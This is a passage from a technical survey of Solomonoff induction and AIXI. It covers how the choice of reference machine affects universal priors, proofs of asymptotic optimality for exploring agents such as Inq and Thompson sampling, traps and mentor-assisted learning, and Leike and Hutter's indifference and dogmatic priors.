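C_V(x) = min { V(M) : M is a physical device that emits x }.

The prior weight of a device M is proportional to e^(−λV(M)), where λ > 0 sets how quickly the weight falls as the volume V(M) grows.

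This proposal has an answer to relabelling. A device that scrambles its output needs extra parts, so it takes up more space than one that doesn't. A device with a million-bit random string built in also needs space to store it. Özkural therefore argues that one can't shuffle programs at will, because any substantial reordering requires extra physical resources.

Several choices still remain. Özkural imagines a device that emits photons, with each frequency standing for a symbol. Swapping the meanings of two frequencies changes the message but not the device, because the meanings are set in the reader's codebook. The unit of complexity is also open. Besides volume, Özkural proposes six measures based on energy or on action (energy multiplied by time), and physics doesn't determine which of the seven a prior should use.

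The weighting also depends on λ. If two devices have volumes of 10 and 20 units, the smaller one gets about 22,000 times the weight of the larger when λ is 1, but only 2.7 times when λ is 0.1. Özkural calls 1 the unbiased choice and favours Planck units, the natural units of fundamental physics, but adds that a smaller λ may be preferable for physical reasons.

Using physics as the machine is also awkward if the prior is supposed to explain how we learn, because which device is smallest depends on the laws of nature, and people discovered those laws by induction. Özkural acknowledges that science still has no complete description of computation at the lowest level of the universe. The proposal may describe a fact independent of us, but nobody could use that fact before learning a lot of physics.

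### Averaging over machines

Müller wanted weights for machines in order to average over them. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (Young, 2026) examines whether almost any such average would cancel out the quirks of individual machines. Young gives every universal machine a positive weight and calls the weights a hyperprior, a prior over priors. The main theorem is that these averages form exactly the class of ordinary Solomonoff priors.

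An average of the machines' priors is also a Solomonoff prior. Each machine's prior is a mixture of hypotheses, so the average is a mixture of the same hypotheses, each weighted by its average weight across the machines. The result of Wood and colleagues implies that some single machine has those weights.

The converse takes an extra step. Take any Solomonoff prior ξ, and any average c over all universal machines. Because c is itself a hypothesis in Levin's class, ξ gives it some positive weight. Remove a small part δ of that weight and rescale what is left, and the result is another Solomonoff prior ξ′, so that

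ξ = (1 − δ) · ξ′ + δ · c.

The right-hand side is an average over all machines, since c covers them all. If δ is 0.001, ξ′ has at least 99.9% of the hyperprior and the other priors share the rest. So even the prior of Müller's bad machine is an average over every universal machine, with suitably chosen weights.

The two toy machines from the start show the same thing on a small scale. The first gives endless zeros a weight of 1/2 and alternation 1/4, and the second swaps these weights. After a single 0, an equal average of the machines makes 0 and 1 equally likely. After rescaling the probabilities to sum to 1, the probability of another 0 is 62% if the first machine has 90% of the hyperprior and 38% if the second does. The machines' quirks cancel only if the hyperprior balances them, and someone has to decide what counts as balanced. Averaging over hyperpriors doesn't help, because the theorem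 applies again and the result belongs to the same class.

Young accepts that the method depends on the hyperprior just as Solomonoff's depends on the machine. Its advantage is that it can learn from a collection of separate sequences. If the source of the sequences has a weight of 1/1,024 in the hyperprior, the extra log loss on the whole collection is at most ten bits, however many sequences it contains. In effect, the data determine the machine, though as usual there is no guarantee about the first few sequences.

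### An agreed machine

Perhaps people can agree on a machine without proving that it is special, just as they agree on the length of a metre. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Aram Ebtekar, Hutter and Danica Sutherland, September 2026) suggests looking for a "Schelling point", an option that stands out enough for people to settle on it independently. The paper puts everything a particular person knows on a separate read-only tape, q, which programs can consult.

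The tape makes the disagreement about languages much less important. Someone who prefers Lisp can put a Lisp interpreter on the tape, and a program can then run Lisp code by giving the interpreter's address. In the paper's coding, pointing to entry number 1,000 takes 19 bits. Simplicity then depends on what a person has access to, so the text of *Hamlet* is simple for anyone with a copy or an internet connection.

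In return for giving up absolute simplicity, Ebtekar and colleagues obtain a bound that assumes nothing about where the data come from. Let M^q be the universal prior with access to q. Then for any data x and any rival predictor with code p,

loss of M^q on x − loss of the rival on x ≤ (information that p has about x beyond what q has) + constant.

A rival predictor that contains next year's sporting results can beat M^q by a wide margin, but nobody can write that predictor today. The paper also proves that a short program can't be expected to generate such information, even with random bits. The bound therefore applies to every predictor that a person could realistically build from what is on the tape.

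The constant depends on U, and Ebtekar and colleagues propose choosing U to keep such constants small. They also acknowledge that any finite tape could be built into another machine, which would make the same predictions without a tape. The arbitrary choice has therefore moved from the machine to the tape and how it is organised. Entries with short addresses count as simple, so a tape with a gruesome interpreter at address 1 favours gruesome predictions.

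Information on the tape also has a weaker effect than information in the sequence itself. If a record of n zeros begins the sequence, the probability that the next bit is a 1 goes to zero as n grows. If the zeros are on the tape instead, that probability stays above some fixed positive number for every n, because a program that ignores the tape and prints a 1 keeps its full weight. It doesn't have to print the zeros first. The fixed number depends on the agreed machine, so the convention can still affect the next prediction after a record of any length. Agreeing on a machine would make researchers' results comparable, but it gives no reason to believe the predictions.

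### The machine as a store of knowledge

Solomonoff came to think that the search was misguided. According to Özkural, Solomonoff reported having found an objective universal device but dismissed it because it contained no prior information. In his later view, people build what they already know into their choice of machine, and the theory needs this subjectivity. Özkural tries to accommodate this by giving the physical machine access to a memory bank of prior knowledge, which plays much the same role as the tape used by Ebtekar and colleagues.

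Potapov and Rodionov (2012) take the same attitude to agents in *Extending Universal Intelligence Models with Formal Notion of Representation*. Even with unlimited computing power, an unbiased agent might need a very long time to learn enough about the world to survive. They want an agent that can still learn anything but is "biased towards our world", and they see the choice of reference machine as a convenient way to introduce that bias.

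They also describe how an agent could acquire some of it. A representation, in their sense, is a program that turns short descriptions into data, as a graphics program turns a list of shapes into a picture. Suppose an agent has 1,000 images that each take 50,000 bits to describe separately, including 10,000 bits for features they all share. Describing the shared features once reduces the total from 50 million bits to about 40 million, and the agent can reuse the representation for new images. If the agent changes to another machine, it can put a compiler in front of the representation, and all comparisons between descriptions stay the same. The choice of machine then affects only how easily the agent finds the representation.

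This is a sensible way to build a predictor, and it fits the ordinary Bayesian view that a prior expresses someone's opinion. But it abandons the claim that the prior is neutral, and it leaves open where the knowledge came from, since experience can't be the whole answer. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* illustrates this with a toy model of evolution. Each creature is born with a fixed rule that assigns one of 19 outputs to each of 19 inputs. Each day, all creatures receive the same input, and only those that return it unchanged survive. After the inputs 4, 8 and 11, every survivor handles those three correctly. But if the original population contained all possible rules in equal numbers, only one survivor in 19 will survive the next new input, the same proportion as on the first day. Selection improves performance on new inputs only if the original population already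 favoured some rules over others.

Nor does knowledge single out a machine, since an ordinary machine and one that starts swapping symbols tomorrow fit all existing records equally well.

### Asserting only what every machine agrees on

The other way to drop the search is to make only claims that don't depend on the machine. Much of the theory of Kolmogorov complexity already consists of such claims. Bauwens and colleagues point out that the complexity of a pair of strings is at most the sum of their separate complexities plus a term logarithmic in their length. They note that this bound still holds if a constant is added to every complexity. Other theorems need a small change. Altering a function slightly can change whether it is computable, but the usual proof that complexity is uncomputable also shows that every function within a constant of it is uncomputable, and this holds on all machines.

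Some statements about complexity can't be made independent of the choice of universal machine. For example, all complexities are even on some machines and odd on others. A less trivial example concerns a program that can look up whether given strings have complexities below given numbers, but must fix all its lookups in advance. Whether such a program could solve every problem of the same kind as the halting problem depends on which machine defines the complexities.

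Müller's later work in physics makes this restriction a principle. *Law without law* (2017) defines a universal prior with an arbitrary machine and uses it to derive what an observer should expect to see. *Realism about the external world* gives a shorter, slightly updated version of the theory, called Algorithmic Idealism. It describes a person at any moment as a string of bits, and treats the universal prior as giving the objective chance of each possible next state, without assuming a physical world. The theory includes only statistical claims that hold for every universal machine. The machine must stay fixed as the string grows, so one cannot choose a new machine to suit each observation.

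McQueen and Müller similarly compare ways of writing states as strings to coordinates in general relativity, which physicists use to describe events but which don't affect their predictions. The analogy works well for long-run claims. For example, if a computable process generates the bits, the predictions converge to that process's probabilities whichever machine one uses. Müller uses results of this kind to explain why there seems to be a stable external world.

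But the analogy creates a problem for single events. In relativity, a clock's reading when it meets another clock is the same in all coordinates, so relativity predicts definite numbers for particular events. In this theory, however, the chance that the next bit after a given string x is a 1 can be close to 0 on one machine and close to 1 on another. By its own rule, the theory therefore makes no prediction about that chance, even though its second postulate is about what will happen to you next.

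A similar gap appears in recent work on predictors and agents. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) considers a predictor trained on data from one machine's prior and tested on data from another's. The guarantee keeps the same form, but if the complexities the two machines assign differ by at most c bits, the weight of a hypothesis can change by a factor of up to 4ᶜ. This factor is about a million for c = 10 and about 10⁶⁰ for c = 100.

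In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues study agents that predict their own actions as well as their surroundings. They fix one canonical machine and note that choosing another would change complexities by at most a constant. One of their main results is that, under a Solomonoff prior, an agent's own behaviour always carries some information about its environment, including other agents in it. A world with two similar agents has a shorter description than a world with two unrelated ones, so it gets more weight. An agent that treats its own choice as evidence about a similar agent may therefore cooperate where it would defect under standard game theory.

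Whether the agent cooperates depends on how strong the evidence is. Suppose two agents get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing. If an agent expects the other to make the same choice with probability q, cooperating is worth 3q and defecting is worth q + 5(1 − q), so cooperation is better only when q is above 5/7. A theorem that guarantees some positive link between the agents does not determine whether q is 0.6 or 0.9. Until the agents have learned more about each other, q depends on the weights in the prior, so two agents using one reference machine may cooperate where the same two agents using another would not.

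## From 2010: agents that become optimal in the long run, and what it costs

Orseau (2010), in *Optimality Issues of Universal Greedy Agents with Static Priors*, proved that AIXI is not guaranteed to learn to act as well as an agent that knows the environment, and that no other fixed prior would change this. Hutter had conjectured that AIXI would do something like this. If an agent could start with a poor prior and still learn this well from experience, the choice of reference machine might eventually stop mattering, even if no machine stands out as the right one.

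### Why AIXI stops exploring

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, give an example small enough to calculate. An agent has two actions. Action 0 always gives a reward of 1/2. Action 1 gives either 0 forever, or 0 until some step i and 1 from then on. The agent assigns probability 1/2 to action 1 giving 0 forever, and probability 1/(2(i+1)(i+2)) to its rewards of 1 starting at step i, for each i = 0, 1, 2, … Each reward counts 90% as much as the one before.

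At step 0 it makes sense to try action 1. With probability 1/4 the action already gives a reward of 1, and the agent can then earn 1 at every step. Otherwise the agent loses one step's reward and goes back to action 0. Trying action 1 has a value of 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.5875, compared with 0.5 for staying with action 0.

If the agent tries action 1 at step 100 and gets no reward, this rules out every starting step up to 100 and raises the probability of "never" to 102/103. Another attempt is worth at most 102/103 × 0.45 + 1/103 × 1, or about 0.455, so the agent stays with action 0. Waiting doesn't change this, because action 0 gives the same reward under every hypothesis and so provides no evidence. With these numbers, any failed attempt at step 9 or later ends exploration permanently. If action 1 starts to give reward at step 1,000, the agent gets only half the available reward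 from then on.

Unlike the agent that was too afraid of a harmful lever to pull it, this one faces no danger. It tried the other action, reasonably concluded that more attempts weren't worth the cost, and turned out to be wrong. Orseau calls this the "good enough effect". Leike gives a short version of the general proof:

1. Take an environment μ in which one action always pays 1/2. The other leads into a stretch of zero rewards and then back to the start. An agent that enters at step t finds a stretch so long that only a fraction 1/t of its discounted future lies beyond it.
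2. Suppose AIXI enters the stretch infinitely often. The true value of its policy at those moments is at most 1/t, which goes to zero. AIXI learns to predict the value of its own policy, so its estimate must go to zero too.
3. But AIXI never gives μ less than its original weight w, and in μ it could have a value of 1/2 by staying out. Its estimate of the best it can do is therefore at least w/2. This contradicts step 2, so AIXI enters the stretch for the last time at some point.
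4. Change the environment after that point, so that the other action leads to a reward of 1 forever. AIXI sees exactly the same history as before and never finds out.

The proof needs only positive weights, so it applies to every reference machine. AIXI still meets its own standard of optimality. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes AIXI as naturally ceasing to explore once it is certain enough, and as optimal only relative to its prior. This position is consistent, but it means accepting that the prior may always matter.

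### Strong and weak asymptotic optimality

Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, asked whether any other agent could do what AIXI could not. For a policy π in an environment μ, let h be everything that has happened before step t. The policy's shortfall at that step is

dₜ = V*(μ, h) − V(π, μ, h),

where V* is the highest value that any policy could achieve from that point on, and V is the value of continuing with π. The two standards are

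- strong asymptotic optimality: dₜ → 0 as t grows;
- weak asymptotic optimality: (d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ)/n → 0 as n grows.

In both cases this must happen with probability 1 in every environment of the class. A policy that makes a bad mistake at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on can be weakly optimal, since it makes only 20 mistakes in the first million steps, but it isn't strongly optimal because the mistakes never end. Hutter's self-optimising property is stricter than either, since it requires convergence on every possible history, not only on those the policy produces.

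What an agent can achieve depends on its effective horizon, the number of steps that contain nearly all the weight of its discounted future rewards. If each reward counts 99% as much as the one before, the next 459 steps always contain 99% of the remaining weight. If the reward at step k has weight 1/(k(k+1)), the horizon grows with the agent's age, and at step t the next t steps contain half of the remaining weight.

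Lattimore and Hutter considered all deterministic computable environments and proved three negative results. The easiest to prove is that no computable policy is even weakly optimal. The proof uses Putnam's argument, with rewards in place of predictions. For any computable policy, one can build an environment that computes the policy's next action and gives a reward of 1 only for a different action.

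They also proved that no policy is strongly optimal if its discount is computable. Suppose "up" always gives a reward of 1/2 and "down" gives none. A strongly optimal policy must eventually stop playing "down" in long blocks, since each block would lose it a fixed share of its value. Let T be a step after which the policy never again plays "down" for a block covering a quarter of its discounted future. A second environment is the same except that, after step T, a block of that length unlocks a reward of 1 for every further "down". The policy never unlocks this reward, so its value is at most 1/2, while a policy that always plays "down" has a value of at least 3/4.

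The third result is that even weak optimality is impossible with the weights 1/(k(k+1)). To rule out a hidden reward, an agent of age t would have to explore for another t steps. If it keeps doing this, it spends a substantial fraction of its time exploring, and its average shortfall doesn't go to zero.

With a constant horizon, however, weak optimality is possible. Lattimore and Hutter's agent keeps a list of all deterministic computable environments and acts as if the first one that fits its history were true. At step t it also starts a burst of random actions with probability 1/t, and the burst lasts log t steps. It starts about 14 bursts on average in the first million steps, and the share of its time spent exploring shrinks toward zero. But it never stops starting new bursts, and eventually one follows the best plan by chance for long enough to expose any error in the agent's model that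 substantially reduces its reward.

### Three agents that keep exploring

Later agents also handle random environments, and they choose more carefully what to explore. Tor Lattimore's BayesExp, from a 2013 thesis, adds planned exploration to AIXI. Before each action, it calculates how much it could expect to learn about which environment it is in. If that amount is above a threshold that falls over time, it spends one effective horizon learning as much as possible. Otherwise it acts as AIXI would.

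Thompson sampling is a method from the 1930s for choosing between uncertain treatments or slot machines. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016) extended it to every countable class of environments. The agent draws one environment at random, using its current probabilities, follows the best policy for that environment for one effective horizon, and then draws again. The true environment keeps a positive probability, so the agent keeps drawing it. When the agent draws an environment that overstates the rewards, those rewards fail to appear and the environment loses probability. Leike and colleagues proved that the expected shortfall goes to zero, which they call asymptotic optimality in mean.

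Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019), in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, were the first to reach the strong standard for all computable environments. Their agent is called Inq, short for Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner. At each step it does the following:

1. For each length m, find the m-step plan from which it expects to learn the most, measured by how far its probabilities for the different environments should move. These plans are called expeditions.
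2. Add the expeditions that it could have started in the last few steps and would not yet have finished.
3. Give the next action of each expedition a probability proportional to the expected learning, with a maximum of 1/(m²(m+1)).
4. Choose an action with these probabilities. Use the remaining probability for the action that AIXI would choose.
5. Update all beliefs by Bayes' rule and return to step 1.

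The maximum probability is 1/2 for a one-step expedition and 1/36 for a three-step one. Inq draws again at every step, so completing a three-step expedition this way takes three draws, with a combined chance of at most 1 in 46,656.

The proof requires the prior to have finite entropy, so that there is only a finite amount to learn. Cohen and colleagues ensure this by making the weights fall slightly faster than 2^(−K). The expected learning from every expedition then goes to zero, and so does the probability of exploring. If Inq has nothing left to learn from even the most informative plan of a given length, it must already predict the results of every plan of that length accurately, including those it never follows, whereas AIXI's predictions become accurate only for what it actually does. Inq can therefore choose the best plan.

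| Agent | What goes to zero | Condition on the horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Lattimore and Hutter's agent | average shortfall, in deterministic environments | constant |
| BayesExp | average shortfall | grows more slowly than the agent's age |
| Thompson sampling | expected shortfall | none |
| Inq | the shortfall itself, with probability 1 | bounded |

These guarantees hold for any reference machine, as long as the true environment has positive weight and, for Inq, the prior has finite entropy. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) described an agent called AIQI, which estimates the values of actions directly instead of modelling the environment. Its shortfall eventually stays below a chosen margin ε, and if several such agents interact, each eventually responds almost optimally to the others.

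### How Inq avoids the impossibility result

The theorem that no policy is strongly optimal covers only deterministic policies, as Leike emphasises, so Inq does not contradict it. The proof needs a step after which the policy never again explores for a whole block, so that one can hide a reward there. An agent that explores at random may have no such step. For example, if it explores with probability 1/t at step t, it still explores infinitely often even though the probability goes to zero.

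Randomness alone isn't enough, as Thompson sampling shows. Leike and colleagues describe an environment in which a hidden reward might lie two moves away, and each move gives up some reward. Occasionally the agent draws a hypothesis that places the hidden reward there and commits to the matching plan for a whole horizon. After the first move it would do best to turn back, but it makes the second move too. With a discount of 0.9, its expected value at that point is at least 0.045 below the optimum. This becomes rarer but never stops, so Thompson sampling isn't strongly optimal. Inq draws again before the second move and will probably turn back, which keeps its shortfall small even in the middle of an expedition.

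The impossibility theorem also covers constant horizons, so Inq's bounded horizon does not explain the difference. Inq needs a bounded horizon because its predictions become accurate for any fixed number of steps ahead, but not necessarily for a growing number. Cohen and colleagues "tenuously suspect" that no agent with an unbounded horizon can be strongly optimal in all computable environments. Inq is also incomputable, like every agent that meets this standard for the full class.

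### Tests in small mazes

All of this was theory until 2017, when Aslanides, Leike and Hutter compared approximations of these agents in 10 × 10 mazes in *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*. The agent started in the top left corner and could sense only whether there was a wall on each side. It lost 1 point for walking over an empty tile and 10 for bumping into a wall. One hidden dispenser gave 100 points with probability 0.75 each time the agent was on it. The agents planned 6 steps ahead with 600 simulated futures per decision and a discount of 0.99, and the results were averages over 50 runs.

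In one version, the agent had to learn only where the dispenser was. In another, it also had to learn the maze's layout. AIXI effectively stopped exploring after about 150 steps in both, but it had seen more of the maze in the second version, where it had more to learn. In a larger maze with several dispensers, it settled for a poor one and never found the best.

Thompson sampling did worse than AIXI, although only Thompson sampling has a long-run guarantee. It searched slowly because each time it drew a possible location for the dispenser, it went there and waited for the rest of its planning period. It also couldn't plan a route to a location more than 6 steps away. Planning 10 steps ahead with a fixed time of 100 milliseconds per action narrowed the gap. In 2019, Cohen and colleagues ran Inq with the same settings. It did about as well as BayesExp and Thompson sampling on the 10 × 10 grid,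 and on a 20 × 20 grid Inq and BayesExp both beat Thompson sampling.

These experiments show clearly how the agents behave, but they can't test the theorems, which concern infinite time and unlimited planning. They also provide little evidence about reference machines, because AIXI started with a uniform prior. The closest they came to testing the effect of a reference machine was with an agent that always acted on the simplest hypothesis not yet ruled out, where "simplest" meant earliest in a list of locations that began near the start. When the dispenser gave a reward every time, this agent clearly beat AIXI, which often went deep into the maze before it had finished searching nearby.

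### Traps count as success

The shortfall compares the agent with the best policy from the agent's current position, however the agent got there. In the two-door example, an agent behind the wrong door has a shortfall of zero, because no policy could do better from there. Every policy, even one that picks the bad door on purpose, is strongly optimal in both environments from the second step on.

Lattimore and Hutter pointed this out in 2011 and thought it unavoidable for learning in environments with irreversible choices. Cohen and colleagues give the example of an agent that destroys itself on the first step and receives a reward of 0 from then on. This agent satisfies the strong definition, and they concede that their theorem is "not a guarantee of efficacy".

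One might reply that the definition merely permits traps, and that a sensible agent would avoid them anyway. The 2020 paper by Cohen and colleagues shows that this is usually impossible. They assume that the true environment offers no way to get almost the maximum reward forever. Take any plan that a program can describe, including one that might destroy the agent, and any kind of situation that keeps recurring:

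1. Suppose a strongly optimal agent tries the plan in that situation only a finite number of times, say seven.
2. There is another computable environment that behaves exactly like the true one until the eighth attempt, and then pays the maximum reward forever.
3. The agent never makes the eighth attempt, so it has the same experience in both environments. In the second one it keeps passing up a value of 1 and gets less. Its shortfall there doesn't go to zero, which contradicts strong optimality.
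4. The agent must therefore try the plan infinitely often. If each attempt destroys it with a probability of at least 1%, its chance of surviving 100 attempts is at most 37%, and for 1,000 attempts it is below 1 in 20,000.

With probability 1, a strongly optimal agent ends up either destroyed or "incapacitated", Cohen and colleagues' term for an agent that at some point stops having recurring chances to destroy itself. They use this term because an agent with normal abilities in the real world always has such chances. A slightly weaker version of the result holds for weakly optimal agents. For BayesExp, Thompson sampling and Inq, the conclusion holds even without the assumption about the maximum reward.

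One of the three researchers recalls wondering as a child whether a person who jumped from high enough would fly. The child thought it unlikely and never tried, but was bothered by the possibility of missing out forever. An asymptotically optimal agent would have to jump to find out, so AIXI's decision to stop exploring looks less like a defect, and Cohen and colleagues call it reasonable.

### Regret

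A natural remedy is to measure losses from the beginning, so that falling into a trap counts against the agent. Regret does this. After m steps it is

R(π, μ) = (highest expected total reward of any policy in μ) − (expected total reward of π in μ).

An agent learns well by this measure if its regret grows more slowly than m, because the average loss per step then goes to zero. For a row of K slot machines, the best worst-case guarantee is on the order of √(Km), which is about 3,000 lost rewards for ten machines and a million pulls.

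If the class contains traps, no policy has such a guarantee. With the two doors, even tossing a coin gives an expected regret of m/2 in both environments, which grows in proportion to m. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) calls this the "Heaven or Hell" problem. An untried action could lead to either, so the agent risks a large loss whether it tries the action or ignores it. Asymptotic optimality, by contrast, is too easy to satisfy in the two-door environments.

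Leike and colleagues avoid the difficulty by assuming that mistakes are recoverable. An agent might follow the worst possible policy until step t and then switch to the best one. An environment is recoverable if the value lost this way, compared with having acted well from the start, goes to zero as t grows. They prove that an agent whose expected shortfall goes to zero has sublinear regret in every recoverable environment, provided the discount weights are positive, never increase and give a horizon that grows more slowly than the agent's age. Thompson sampling therefore has sublinear regret in these environments, whatever its prior.

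Whether an environment counts as recoverable depends partly on the agent's horizon. Suppose it takes 20 unrewarded steps to walk back from a bad place. With a constant discount of 0.95, those steps carry 64% of the weight on future rewards at any age, so the loss never shrinks. Leike and colleagues suggest weighting step t by e^(−√t)/√t instead. The next 20 steps then carry about 60% of the weight at step 100 but only 1% at step 1,000,000, when the walk back hardly matters. However, Inq's proof requires a bounded horizon, under which many environments that we would normally call forgiving don't count as recoverable. Inq's stronger guarantee therefore implies low regret in fewer environments.

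### Asking for help

If an agent can't learn about dangers safely by itself, someone else could explore for it. In 2020 Cohen and colleagues proposed an agent called Mentee, which explores by letting a mentor choose its actions. It defers to the mentor more often when it expects to learn more. In the long run it performs at least as well as the mentor, and the probability that it defers goes to zero. In a small maze with traps and a weak mentor, it did better than both the mentor and the asymptotically optimal agents.

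Plaut and colleagues proved that the agent's regret, measured against the mentor from the same starting point, and the number of questions it asks both grow more slowly than time, even if some mistakes are permanent and the agent never sees exactly the same situation twice. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) had already shown that the total chance of a catastrophe, not just the average per step, can go to zero. The agent must be able to tell when a situation resembles earlier ones, which is harder if situations differ in many ways. If they differ along n dimensions, the bound on regret after T steps grows like T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). For ten dimensions, leaving constants aside, the bound on average regret takes about 10²² steps to fall to 0.1.

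These agents need a mentor who avoids the dangers. This is often a reasonable requirement, but it means their safety comes from the mentor's knowledge and not from a learning rule that works in every environment.

### What a guarantee in the limit is worth

Independence from the prior still has some value for agents without a mentor. In a recoverable environment, two Thompson sampling agents with very different reference machines will both eventually earn close to the best possible average reward, while two AIXI agents that differ in the same way might not.

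But the guarantee puts no limit on how long this takes. With a constant discount, an agent that acts at random for a billion steps and then starts Inq from scratch is still strongly optimal. Lattimore and Hutter's agent has a similar problem. With a discount of 0.99, its effective horizon is 459 steps, but its bursts last only log t steps. If the logarithm is to base 2, its bursts can't last 459 steps until step 2⁴⁵⁹, or about 10¹³⁸. Leike and colleagues give no rate of convergence for Thompson sampling either, and think one is probably impossible for such a large class of environments.

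Until then the prior still matters. Leike and colleagues note that the universal mixture can itself be one of the hypotheses, with a weight as close to 1 as we like. If its weight is 99.9%, Thompson sampling draws it 999 times out of 1,000 and does what AIXI would do, so all the extra exploration comes from the remaining draws.

Exploration can also reduce reward in the short run. In another of their examples, one slot machine pays 0.99 every time. Among 100 others, one pays 1 and the rest pay nothing. With a discount of 0.9, a Bayesian agent stays with the first machine and gets 0.01 less per pull than the best machine pays. Thompson sampling tries about 50 of the others before it finds the best one, and it then needs about 5,000 pulls to make up what it lost while searching. The Bayesian agent is therefore the better choice for someone who will make only a few hundred pulls.

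In the two-lever example, any asymptotically optimal agent must at some point pull lever B, which might end all rewards, because B might also be the better lever. The agent can't tell which is true before it pulls B, so it will pull B even if B is harmful. A prior that gives the harmful hypothesis a probability of 90%, or even 99.9999%, can delay the pull but can't prevent it.

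## 2015: universal priors that make AIXI fail

Orseau proved that AIXI can stop exploring too early on any reference machine, but did not establish how much harm a badly chosen machine can do. In their 2015 paper on bad universal priors, Leike and Hutter showed that some universal priors make AIXI indifferent between all its actions, and others make it follow nearly any given policy. They concluded that there can be no counterpart to the invariance theorem for AIXI. In his thesis, Leike calls these results a serious challenge to Hutter's expectation that AIXI would be universally optimal.

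### A machine that scrambles actions

The first construction concerns an agent with a finite lifetime of m steps, whose discount gives no weight to anything later. Let there be two actions, 0 and 1, and let U be an ordinary reference machine. Leike and Hutter's machine U′ does the following:

1. It reads the first m bits of its program as a key.
2. At step k it looks at the k-th bit of the key. If that bit is 1, it swaps the agent's action for the other one.
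3. It runs the rest of the program as U would, using the actions that result.

U′ is universal, because a key of m zeros leaves every action unchanged. When coin flips supply the program, all keys are equally likely, so whatever the agent does, the actions that reach U are equally likely to be any sequence of m zeros and ones. Every policy therefore has the same expected reward, and AIXI's behaviour depends only on how it breaks ties. Leike and Hutter call the resulting prior the indifference prior.

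Experience doesn't help, because each step has its own bit of the key. An agent that earns a reward with action 0 at step 1 has learned only about the first bit.

This machine is easy to reject because it has no programs of m bits or fewer and works only for the lifetime it was built for. If the key has 100 bits and the agent lives for 1,000 steps, the agent's actions matter as usual in the last 900. Leike and Hutter point out that this resembles the known weakness of Solomonoff's error bound on short data.

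### The dogmatic prior

Their second construction has a lasting effect and needs a much smaller change to the machine. Take any computable policy π, any universal mixture ξ and a small number ε. Then define an environment ν with two rules:

- As long as the agent has always acted as π would, ν produces observations and rewards with exactly the probabilities that ξ gives them.
- After the first action that π would not have taken, ν pays a reward of 0 forever. Leike and Hutter call this hell.

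The new prior is the mixture

ξ′ = ½ · ν + (ε/2) · ξ.

Because π is computable, ν belongs to the class of environments that AIXI considers. Every environment in this class has a positive weight in ξ and therefore in ξ′, so ξ′ is also a universal prior. Leike and Hutter call it dogmatic because the agent follows π like an ideology to avoid hell.

With ε = 0.01, the weights are 0.5 for ν and 0.005 for ξ. If we rescale them to add up to one, ν has 99.01% and ξ has 0.99%. An agent that has obeyed π so far reasons as follows:

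1. Everything it has seen was exactly as probable under ν as under ξ. Bayes' rule therefore multiplies both weights by the same number, and ν remains 100 times as probable as ξ, even after a million steps.
2. If the agent deviates, it expects nothing from ν. The other 0.99% of the prior can promise at most a reward of 1 per step. Deviating is therefore worth at most 0.01/1.01, or 0.0099.
3. ν and ξ agree about what happens if the agent goes on obeying, so obeying is worth whatever ξ expects from π.
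4. If that is more than 0.01, obeying is the only optimal action.

Suppose that π earns 0.02 at every step, that some other action would earn 1, and that ε is 0.01. AIXI learns to predict the value of its own policy, so its estimate approaches 0.02. Once the estimate stays above ε, the agent follows π forever. It would deviate only if it came to expect almost no reward from following π, because then it would have little to lose. With a smaller ε, the agent would accept even less. If ε were one in a million, it would settle for a reward of 0.000002 per step.

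The agent with two levers was pessimistic about one action, but this prior makes AIXI pessimistic about every departure from π at every step. π can be any rule that a program can carry out, including "always do nothing". Meulemans and colleagues use this prior as their main example of how a universal prior can keep AIXI from ever learning to act optimally.

### Why accurate predictions don't help

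The dogmatic agent still predicts well, since its total logarithmic loss never exceeds that of ξ by more than log₂ 101, or about 6.7 bits. While the agent obeys π, the rescaled prior gives its history exactly the same probability as ξ does, so there is no extra loss. If it ever deviated and earned a reward, it would incur the full 6.7 bits, and the reward would rule out ν at once.

Young notes that a poor choice of machine can make the bounds on prediction error arbitrarily large. Even a small bound doesn't guarantee that an agent will perform well. AIXI can give up 98% of the available reward forever with an extra loss of at most 6.7 bits.

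In Leike and Hutter's example, the agent earns 1 for each bit it guesses correctly. If every bit is 0, a policy π that guesses 0 at every third step and 1 at the others earns 1/3 on average, less than the 1/2 that coin tossing would earn. With a dogmatic prior for π, AIXI makes the same guesses. It soon predicts that a guess of 1 will earn nothing, which implies that the next bit is 0. It still guesses 1 whenever π does, because it assigns 99% probability to the correct guess ending all its rewards.

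The bound on prediction error counts only mistakes about what actually happened. At every step, the agent is wrong about what would happen if it guessed differently, but the bound doesn't count those mistakes.

One reply is to shorten the agent's horizon. Hutter had proved that AIXI succeeds at sequence prediction if it cares only about the next reward. The example shows why. An agent with a discount of 0.9 expects at least 0.30 from continuing to obey, even just before two wrong guesses. An agent with a one-step horizon expects almost nothing from a wrong guess, so even a small chance of a reward for the other guess eventually leads it to try that guess. Leike and Hutter call this agent "so hedonistic that no threat of hell can deter it". Its first correct guess then rules out ν.

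This reply doesn't extend far beyond prediction. If obeying earns 0.02 at every step, even an agent with a horizon of one step keeps obeying, because it expects at most 0.0099 from disobeying. Such an agent also can't solve any problem that requires giving up a reward now for a larger one later.

### Worlds without a permanent hell

Another reply is that hell may be impossible. In an ergodic Markov decision process, no mistake ends all rewards, and Leike and Hutter accept Hutter's self-optimising theorem for such environments as an exception.

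But Leike stresses that the theorem covers only agents whose mixture contains only ergodic environments. If the real world is ergodic but the agent's prior still includes ν, as AIXI's does, the agent never learns that ν is false.

The theorem also needs a growing horizon, because otherwise a temporary hell can be nearly as bad as a permanent one. If the discount stays at 0.99, an environment could withhold all rewards for 459 steps after a deviation and then let the agent return. The environment would be ergodic, but deviating would be worth at most about 0.01. An agent that looks far enough ahead would lose little by going 459 steps without reward to find out what deviating leads to.

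### Can we rule out such machines?

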